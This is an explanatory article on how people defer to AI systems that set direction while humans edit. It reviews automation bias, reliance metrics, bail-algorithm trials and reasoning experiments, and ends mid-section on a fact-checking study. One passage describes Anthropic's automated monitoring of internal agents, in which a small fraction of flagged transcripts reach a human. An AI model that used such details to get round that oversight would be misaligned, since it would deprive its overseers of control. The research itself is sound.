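# Human deference to AI-led decisions: what happens to decision quality when the AI directs and people edit

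## What it means for an AI to lead and a person to edit

In AI-led work, an AI system chooses the plan, method or strategy, and people review, edit or approve the result. A person defers to the AI when they adopt its choice because the AI made or favoured it, not when they would have chosen the same thing anyway. Psychologists and engineers were asking how far people defer to machines, and whether deferring makes their decisions better or worse, well before language models existed.

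For example, an analyst at a city employment office might give an AI agent (a language-model system that can open files, run code and write documents with little supervision) the records of a job-training programme and ask it to evaluate whether the programme works. The agent measures success by employment six months after the course. It finds that the share of participants in work rose from 40% before the course to 60% after it, and drafts a report recommending more money. The analyst reads the draft closely. She corrects a mislabelled chart, cuts a sentence that claims too much, adds a paragraph on drop-outs and sends the report to her director.

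The example is invented but ordinary. Suppose the office also kept records on people who applied and did not get a place, and that employment among them rose from 40% to 57% over the same months because the local economy was recovering. Compared with that group, the course added about 3 percentage points instead of 20, and the case for expanding it looks much weaker. None of the analyst's corrections changed the method that produced the 20-point estimate. She may have had a reason to keep that method, or she may never have noticed that there was a choice.

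The example involves several jobs that people usually lump together as "using AI". Setting direction means deciding which question to answer, which measure and method to use, and what counts as finished. Carrying out means doing the work that follows from those decisions. Selecting means choosing which of several versions goes forward, and editing means changing, accepting or rejecting what somebody else has proposed or produced. Here the agent set most of the direction and carried it out, and the analyst edited. If she had asked for three evaluations and forwarded one, she would also have been a selector, but only among options the agent had produced. In work that takes several rounds, whoever says what to change next is setting direction again and is the instructor.

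Work is human-led when a person sets the direction, whoever carries it out. If the analyst had specified the comparison group and the outcome measure in two sentences and left all the code and prose to the agent, the work would have been human-led. Even if she rewrote every paragraph of the agent's draft, the work could still be AI-led. The boundary is blurred, since she did choose the programme and the question. A broad request sets some of the direction and leaves the agent to decide the rest.

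### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

An editor usually has the authority to overturn the direction as well as the wording. Two older lines of research have opposite implications for whether she will use that authority.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Early discussion centred on aircraft cockpits. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error occurs when someone acts on a wrong automated instruction. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. An omission error occurs when the machine gives no warning of a problem and the person misses it too. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that identified conflicts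 between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the exercise, considerably fewer of them detected the conflict than when controllers handled the traffic manually. The analyst's mistake, if it was one, resembles an omission error, because the draft did not mark the before-and-after comparison as doubtful and so gave her no prompt to check it.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, explains why automating most of a job can make the rest harder. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could automate and must also monitor the machine, which is exhausting and which people do badly. Because the machine does the daily work, operators lose the practice they need for the rare moments when they must step in, so Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before. The parallel with editing is imperfect, because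 a control-room operator may wait months for a fault, while an editor has the whole product in front of her and can spend an afternoon on it. The loss of practice probably applies better to editing, since an analyst who has not designed an evaluation for two years is likely to find it harder to see what is wrong with one.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person, and forgive its mistakes less readily even when it makes fewer of them. The aversion tends to be stronger when the stakes are high, and when the system acts on its own rather than advising a person who makes the final decision. The findings are mixed, however, and in some experiments people have preferred algorithmic advice, which psychologists call algorithm appreciation.

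When people are averse to using an algorithm, one standard remedy is to let them adjust its output, because a sense of control makes them more willing to use it. Being able to change a few things in the agent's report may likewise make the analyst more willing to accept the rest, whether or not it is sound.

The same person can also show both tendencies at different times. Trust drops after a system's first visible failure and recovers slowly, whereas a long run of reliable performance encourages what researchers call learned carelessness. An editor might therefore distrust a good agent for weeks after one visible error and, a year later, approve a bad plan from it without checking carefully.

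### Why deference is not in itself an error

Following a better judge improves decisions. Suppose the analyst, working alone, would pick a sound method in 60 evaluations out of 100, and the agent would in 80. If she always adopts the agent's method, she will pick a sound one in 20 more evaluations than she would alone. If their success rates were reversed, she would pick a sound one in 20 fewer.

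To get more than 80 cases right, the editor has to recognise when the agent is wrong and she is right. If her errors (40% of cases) and the agent's (20%) are independent, both are wrong in only 8 cases out of 100. An editor who always recognised the sound method when either of them had found it would therefore get 92 right. This is complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Real editors fall short of 92, and an editor who overrules the agent when it is right can end up below 80, worse than if she had approved every decision.

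Overreliance and underreliance are errors in particular cases. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. Underreliance is rejecting or discounting the AI when it is right and one's own judgement is worse. The rate at which editors accept an AI's proposals doesn't measure either error, or even how much editors defer, because they sometimes accept a proposal they already agree with. To separate deference from agreement, an experimenter has to randomise what the AI recommends.

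### How far AI leads in practice

Tests of AI capabilities are a poor guide to how organisations use AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect real-world automation of AI research, or show whether people's ability to oversee that research can keep pace. Records of actual use are a better guide. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several sets of these records, but it is measuring its own product.

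Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions that some 235,000 people ran with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model-based classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and divided them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It credited each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

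By that count, the typical session is human-led. But under this scheme, choosing an approach is a planning decision, so the 30% of planning decisions Claude made include the kind that went unexamined in the employment office. People also had fewer chances to intervene when Claude did most of the planning. Where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, each user prompt led to about 16 actions, compared with about eight where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn across all sessions. At that rate, a person has nearly 10,000 words to check in a typical session of about four turns.

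Knowledge of the subject seems to matter. Claude took about five actions per prompt in sessions rated novice and about 12 in expert sessions. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Novice sessions met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. The comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors. However, Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by noting whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse, and a successful session may make its user look more expert than they are.

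The 70% figure also comes from a model's classification of sessions. The researchers report that their classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, but concede that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. They could not observe whether anyone later used the code. They also excluded non-interactive use, which accounts for a substantial share of activity and in which people presumably steer less.

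A count of who made each decision can obscure who came up with the plan. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers a separate Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which Claude's most common reason for pausing on its own was to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches (35% of pauses). A user who picks one has in a sense made a planning decision, but the agent came up with the options, so the user is closer to selecting a plan than to setting direction.

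That study also measured how much permission people give. New users of Claude Code let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that users who adopt automatic approval are mostly changing how they supervise, not giving up supervision. But the figures don't measure whether people interrupted at the right steps, and automatic approval may be more common among experienced users because those who trusted the agent from the start were more likely to keep using it. Oversight was also less common on harder tasks. Among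 developers who use Claude through its programming interface, The Decoder reports that 87% of the agent's tool calls had some human oversight on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

The shift towards AI-led work has gone much further inside Anthropic. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a prototype R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", performing large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research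 and development at "leads" in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at "collaborates" or above, and no measured area had reached full autonomy.

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and notes that its own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The 26% probably includes both tasks where a high-level prompt left the method open, which are AI-led in the sense defined above, and tasks where the prompt fixed the method and left only the labour. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it.

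With this much delegation, people no longer see most of what the agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before execution and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human. Software now selects most of what the human monitors see. The automated systems look for threats rather than weak methods, though staff no doubt read many of the agents' results in the course of their own work.

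Newer evidence from outside the company concerns the speed of development and does not update the 26%. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data and interviewed Anthropic staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that development was moving at around twice the pace of a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which would leave the biggest decisions about direction with people for now. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of the redacted material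 had more than one plausible interpretation.

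## How deference and decision quality are measured

People may accept an AI's proposal because they defer to it or because they independently agree with it, so the acceptance rate can be high without any deference if both are usually right. Suppose a person and an AI each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and their errors are independent. On average, they will agree on 82 decisions (81 where both are right and one where both are wrong) without seeing each other's answers.

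In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) measured this background agreement at first bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment produced a recommendation in every case, and the researchers randomized whether the judge saw it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge didn't, so showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

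Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define two types of decision that determine the size of such a gap. A decision is "yielding", meaning the person defers, if it would match the recommendation only when the person sees it. It is "contrarian" if it would match only when the person does not see it. All other decisions come out the same either way. The rise in agreement therefore equals the yielding share minus the contrarian share, so the yielding share would be 5.6% of the bail cases if no decisions were contrarian, and larger if some were. Researchers cannot identify which hearings had yielding decisions, because they cannot observe the same hearing both with and without the recommendation.

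### Measuring how far people move

Most laboratory experiments ask participants for their own answer, show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this sequence in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

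Suppose the analyst at the employment office first guesses that the course adds 5 points to employment, then sees the agent's estimate of 20 and settles on 14. Her weight of advice, the share of the gap she closed, is 9/15, or 0.6. Zero would mean that she ignored the agent's figure, and 1 that she adopted it. The ratio is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and an average of 0.5 can mean either that everyone moved halfway or that half the participants adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. The ratio also doesn't show whether a revision improved the estimate. The comparison group put the true effect at about 3 points, so the analyst's revision made hers worse.

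For a choice between options, the equivalent is the switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines this way:

switch rate = decisions switched to match the AI / decisions where person and AI disagreed at first

Leaving out the cases of initial agreement removes most of the problem with the raw agreement rate. But a high switch rate is good if the AI is usually right in those disagreements and bad if it is usually wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore split the disagreements in two:

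relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer against wrong advice / all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Someone who scores 1 on both always recognises which of the two is right. An older convention, used in 10 of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, even when the person was already wrong before seeing the advice. It therefore attributes to the AI mistakes that people would have made without it.

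Researchers need both ratios because a design change can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants shown example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those shown feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than those shown no explanation. A single combined score can hide this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 points with one format of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

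Asking people how much they rely on an AI can't replace observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the recommendation, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation.

### Randomising what the AI favours

The switch rate and both of Schemmer's ratios require an initial answer, given before the person sees the AI's. In AI-led work there usually isn't one, because the editor starts from the AI's draft. An experimenter could ask the editor to write her own plan first, but she would then come to the draft with a direction already in mind, which editors normally don't have.

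Randomised preference avoids this. The experimenter takes two options that people would otherwise choose equally often, lets chance decide which one the AI favours, and records the follow rate *f*, the share of people who end up with the AI's option. If a share *d* of them adopt whatever the AI favours and the others split evenly, then *f* = *d* + (1 − *d*)/2. Solving for *d* gives the AI's influence:

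influence = 2*f* − 1

A follow rate of 50% means no influence, 75% means an influence of 0.5, and 86% means 0.72. The formula still works if one option is more popular to begin with, as long as a fair coin decides which option the AI favours, because the AI then favours the popular option only half the time. If the AI chooses freely, it will probably favour the popular option too, and the follow rate will only measure how often people and the AI agree.

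The figure measures net influence, because people who move away from the AI's choice cancel out some who move towards it. High influence does not necessarily mean that the AI did harm. If both options are equally good, following the AI does not make the decision worse, so an experiment to test whether deference hurts must include pairs in which one option is worse. The design is also somewhat artificial. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many experiments use simulated advisers with preset accuracy, whereas real AI systems' decisions are correlated to some degree with people's. A preference assigned by coin toss has no such correlation, and the AI may argue less convincingly for an option it would not normally recommend.

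### Four yardsticks for decision quality

To judge whether deference helped, researchers need a way to tell which decisions were good. The easiest standard to defend is a known answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person or whether a product review is fake. But tasks with known answers are mostly small, self-contained judgements. Nobody has a known answer for a company's strategy or for the choice of method in most evaluations. Participants are also often unfamiliar with the work. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or crowd workers (people who do short online tasks for pay).

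A later outcome is closer to what organisations care about, although it can take years to arrive and luck affects it. The decision can also determine whether anyone sees the outcome. D'Amour (2025) describes an example from his work with a microlending company in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. If a loan officer approved an applicant whom the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but if the officer refused an applicant whom the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Even a visible outcome can mislead, as the rise in employment after the training course did.

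Experts can rate plans and strategies, and their ratings are available immediately. But fluent writing may sway them, and if they share the AI's blind spots, they will miss the same mistakes the editor misses. Using an AI as the judge costs less but introduces its own biases.

The remaining measure is whether the process was sound, meaning that the person compared the right groups, looked for contrary evidence and drew a conclusion that the evidence supports. A reviewer could have faulted the employment report on these grounds on the day the analyst sent it. Process matters most where there may be no single right answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes about personal and moral advice. The paper also cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less, which is a reason to grade the reasoning even when the conclusion looks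 right. But a sound process sometimes leads to a bad decision, and reviewers have to agree on what counts as sound.

### Three baselines and a worked example

Whatever measure a study uses, the score of a person working with an AI is hard to interpret without the scores of the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gathered 106 experiments to make this comparison. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, the mean quality score on five clinical cases was 28.97 for physicians working alone, 33.62 for physicians working with an AI, and 33.80 for the AI alone. The physicians scored higher with the AI than without it, but not higher than the AI alone. (The researchers describe the physicians' gain as 116.1%, but their scores imply about 16%.) Five cases are too few to settle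 much, but other studies have found the same pattern. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier studies of face matching and reports that people with AI help did not surpass the AI's own accuracy in any of them.

In a hypothetical example, a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, first alone and then with an AI's advice.

| Who is right at first | Decisions | What the person does after the advice | Right in the end |
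|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps the shared answer | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | Switches to the AI in 24 | 24 |
| Only the person | 10 | Switches to the AI in 8 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 76 |

Alone, the person scores 60 and the AI scores 80. With the AI's advice, the person scores 76, which is much better than the person alone but slightly worse than the AI alone. Someone who picked the right answer whenever either of them had it would score 90.

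Relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 2/10, or 0.2. The 8 right answers the person gave up count as overreliance, and the 6 right AI answers the person rejected count as underreliance. The person changed only 32 answers, but the final agreement rate is 92%, which could be mistaken for near-total deference.

The person switched in 80% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in 80% of those where it was wrong. The person could not tell the two apart, and following the AI in a random 80% of disagreements would have done equally well on average. Since the shared answers don't change, the pair's score is 50 + 30 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance). With relative AI reliance at 0.8, relative self-reliance would have to exceed 0.6 for the pair to beat the AI alone, so the person would have to keep at least 7 of the 10 right answers they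 gave where the AI was wrong, instead of 2.

The same habits would make decisions worse with a weaker AI. If only the person were right in 30 decisions and only the AI in 10, the person would score 80 alone, and switching to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements would lower that to 64. The two ratios describe how someone handles disagreement, but the effect on quality also depends on how often the person and the AI are each right.

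### Testing whether advice improves decisions

The Wisconsin court's decisions can't be marked right or wrong like the answers in the invented example, because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the arrestee would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and their colleagues worked out how much an experiment can establish without knowing this.

This method scores each decision by how the arrestee would behave on a signature bond. Cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble is a false positive. A signature bond for someone who goes on to miss a court date or commit a crime is a false negative. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the recommendation, the judge grants 700 signature bonds and 100 of those people get into trouble. In another 1,000 cases with the recommendation, the judge grants 680 and 95 get into trouble, which is 5 fewer false negatives.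 Nobody can count the false positives in either group, but because the cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble. Of those people, 600 got a signature bond in the first group and 585 in the second, so about 15 more must have faced unnecessary cash bail. The recommendation therefore added about 10 errors per 1,000 decisions, a difference that can be calculated without knowing the total number of errors in either group.

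Whether that is worse depends on how much each kind of error matters. If an unnecessary cash bail is *k* times as bad as a false negative, the net change in harm is 15*k* − 5, so the recommendation reduces harm only if *k* is below one third. The method makes this weighting explicit, whereas a plain error rate weights both errors equally.

In the real experiment, which covered 1,891 first-arrest cases, seeing the tool's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge also did not become noticeably better at overriding the tool when it was wrong. The team used interim data and presents the results as an illustration of the method, so they are weak evidence about bail and even weaker evidence about language models, which work very differently from the tool's fixed scoring formula.

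The tool never decided a case alone in the trial, so its performance can only be estimated within a range. The uncertainty comes from cases where the judge set cash bail and the tool would have granted a signature bond, which made up 9.4% of the hearings without a recommendation. Depending on how those people would have behaved, the gap between the tool's error rate and the judge's could be 9.4 points higher or lower than an estimate from the remaining cases. Combining both halves of the trial narrows the range, as D’Amour explains. The team could still conclude that the tool alone would impose unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did.

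This approach defines a correct decision less precisely than an earlier framework by Imai and colleagues, which separated arrestees who would offend only if released from those who would offend whatever the judge decided. The newer method treats cash bail as correct for both groups, although bail prevents no offenses in the second. In return, the method needs weaker assumptions. It still assumes that showing the judge the recommendation affects the arrestee only through the judge's decision, and that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in later ones.

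### Why effects change with repeated exposure

That last assumption is hard to accept when an editor works with the same AI every day. Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over between bail cases and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai's team acknowledged the test might have been too weak to detect it.

Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects of advice at a given point in a series of decisions. Suppose that at the fiftieth decision, people who have never had advice are right 60% of the time, people getting it for the first time 72%, and people who have had it throughout 66%. People who had it for the first 49 decisions and have just lost it are right 55% of the time. The immediate effect is +12 percentage points (72 minus 60). The habituation effect, from having grown used to the AI, is −6 points (66 minus 72). These add up to the global effect of +6 points, the difference between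 always and never having advice. The skilling effect is −5 points (55 minus 60), a sign that people have become worse at deciding on their own.

A trial that reported only the +6 would leave out both the fading benefit and the loss of skill. Even all four numbers don't show why a benefit fades. It can fade because people start approving everything or because they start ignoring the AI, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing participants to find out which.

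Their framework also reveals a weakness in trials that randomise advice case by case, like the one in Wisconsin. By the fiftieth case, everyone has had advice on some of the earlier ones, so the trial can't compare people who have always had advice with people who have never had it. If people follow a mostly accurate AI more readily as they get used to it, such a trial will understate the benefit of using it full-time. If people get advice on half of the cases, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their tendency to follow it grows by up to 20 percentage points, the trial will eventually understate the benefit by 6 points, according to Wang and Baiocchi's formula. If people instead learn to ignore the AI because of its mistakes, the trial will overstate the benefit.

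Their alternative is to start advice late for some people and withdraw it early for others, at staggered times. In a simulation with a carry-over effect half the size of the one above, this design estimated the overall benefit more accurately only with more than about 830 decision-makers. The median number of decision-makers in the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed was 89. Only 51 of those trials examined how effects changed with exposure. An AI tool, Elicit, searched for and screened the trials and extracted their data. When Wang checked the data, she corrected 36 entries on whether a trial had examined such changes.

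The framework covers algorithms that stay fixed and give a single recommendation. Language models write free text in response to prompts and can adapt to a user over time, so an editor and her agent may both change. Wang and Baiocchi leave that case to future work.

### What incentives do to the measurements

Payment can also change how much participants defer. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, found in a search that ended in November 2023. Of these, 52 mentioned bonuses, 8 didn't mention incentives at all, and only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results.

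Participants paid a flat fee can earn it fastest by accepting the AI's answers, so researchers may mistake haste for trust. A bonus for accuracy gives participants a reason to check, but it can also reward blanket deference. In the example of 100 decisions, the person got 76 right by trying to judge when to follow the AI, but would have got 80 by copying it every time. One study in the review paid \$1 for taking part and another \$5 for accuracy above 65%. Under that rule, the same person would miss the bonus working alone, with a score of 60, but could earn it by copying the AI without reading any of the cases. To reward discernment, an experimenter would have to give extra weight to the cases where the AI is wrong.

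The evidence on how much rewards and stakes matter is mixed. Kaur and colleagues cite one experiment in which rewards affected overreliance and another in which the amount at stake made no difference to lay people's trust in a model, at least over the small range it tested. The tasks and outcomes differed too much for a direct comparison. Raees and Papangelis suggest that people are less likely to over-rely when the value of a right answer clearly outweighs the effort of finding it. If they are right, an experiment with bonuses of a few cents is a poor guide to consequential work. The employment-office analyst gets the same salary whether or not she questions the agent's method. She may check it more carefully than a crowd worker would if she expects to defend the report to her director, or less carefully if the director only asks whether it is finished.

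## When people follow wrong advice and when they ignore good advice

In some recent experiments, people who consulted an AI adopted its wrong answers most of the time, while in others people gave too little weight to an accurate AI's advice. The experiments differ in the tasks, how the AI presented its advice and what the researchers counted as a mistake.

### Wrong answers to reasoning problems

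In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Most participants could open a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, beside each problem. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

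The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the AI chat got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with it got 71.0% right when the AI's answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chat opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

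The 79.8% figure overstates how much people deferred, because they were likely to give the AI's wrong answer anyway. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents and then read that answer in the chat counts as having followed the AI. The drop in accuracy is better evidence because it compares randomly assigned groups. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all problems, including those where participants never opened the chat. If an unopened chat had no effect, the whole drop came from the 52.8% of problems where participants did open it. Accuracy on those problems fell by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

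Participants with the chat were also more confident in their answers (77.0% on average, versus 65.3% without it), and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. Participants followed wrong advice more often if they said they trusted AI more, and less often if they scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test.

### How accurate an AI has to be to help

These figures imply a threshold above which access to the AI helps on average. If the AI is right on a share *p* of problems, then

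expected score = 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 31.5 + 39.5*p*

The person's expected accuracy with AI advice exceeds the unaided 45.8% once the AI's accuracy, *p*, is above 36.2%. (The rounded figures in press accounts, 46%, 71% and 31%, give a threshold of 37.5%.) With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the person scores only 67%, 21 points better than working alone but 23 points worse than the AI. The person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is between about 36% and 52%.

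The calculation assumes that people would treat a better AI as they treated this one, which was right about half the time. They might consult a better AI more often and follow it more readily. They would then gain more when it was right and lose more when it was wrong.

Most of the 23-point gap comes from people not consulting the AI. Even if the AI were always right, the formula gives a score of only 71%, because participants left the chat closed on almost half of the problems and did about as well on those as people without it. If they had opened it every time, and it had affected those answers as much as the others, a 90% accurate AI would have raised their score to about 85%. The experiment is therefore also evidence of people missing good advice, although they had no way to know how good it was. An editor who starts from an AI's draft sees the AI's answer every time, so both the gains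 and the losses could be larger in AI-led work.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chat on every problem except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the problem without AI and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. It did not noticeably increase deference. People with the limit opened the chat slightly less often and adopted its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without the limit).

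The time limit made it harder to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave estimate that people found the right answer themselves in 6.2% of wrong-advice consultations under the limit, about 12 percentage points less than without it. Good advice made up for the lack of time. Under the limit, people who used the chat at least twice scored 71.3% when its advice was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. But they chose to use the chat, so they may differ from the others in other ways.

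The third experiment, with 450 people, tested pay combined with feedback. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a \$20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

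| | Without pay or feedback | With pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback raised accuracy in every row, but most when people worked without AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the motivated group and about 12 in the other group, compared with working alone. By the same calculation as before, the AI would have to be right about 53% of the time to help the motivated group and about 31% of the time to help the other group. These thresholds are rough because each participant answered only one problem without AI.

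The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Feedback is hard to reproduce in most offices. The employment-office analyst, for example, may not find out for years, if ever, whether the agent's method was sound. Shaw and Nave did not test remedies that don't depend on knowing the right answer, such as requiring written reasons.

### Whether people still say "I don't know"

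People who don't know an answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

The researchers deliberately chose questions the AI would get wrong. They looked for details that people rarely describe online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost all the questions incorrectly. Three newer models often got the right answer to every question but one. The experiments therefore show how people react when AI advice is wrong and they have no obvious sign of it, but not how often AI advice misleads people about films.

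When nothing was at stake, people without AI answered "I don't know" to between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. People with AI did so for between 1% and 6%. They also gave fewer right answers, 9.2% compared with 27.5%, so some of them must have abandoned an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* pairs this rise with a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, but that fall comes from a different experiment. In the experiment that measured confidence, the fall was from 17% to 1%, and the researchers suspect that asking for confidence ratings encouraged people to guess.

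In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%, almost the same as when they had to ask for advice. An editor is in a similar position because the draft already contains an answer to every question the agent considered.

In three of the experiments, some participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The payments made participants with AI ask for advice slightly less often and give more right answers, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. In the fourth of the five experiments, people playing for money without AI were right 27% of the time and declined 41% of the questions, which works out to an average loss of about half a cent per question. Those with AI were right 16% of the time and declined 8%, an average loss of about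 6 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, because it was usually wrong. But participants weren't told that it was unreliable on these questions. Someone whose own chatbot usually gets film questions right had some reason to trust this one. The researchers acknowledge they have not tested an AI that is usually right, and with such an AI, answering more questions could be an improvement.

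### Fact-checkers who give good predictions too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite problem. They paid 1,501 members of the American public to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true, and they told participants that the estimates were reliable in this sense. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and accurate answers also improved their chance of winning \$20.

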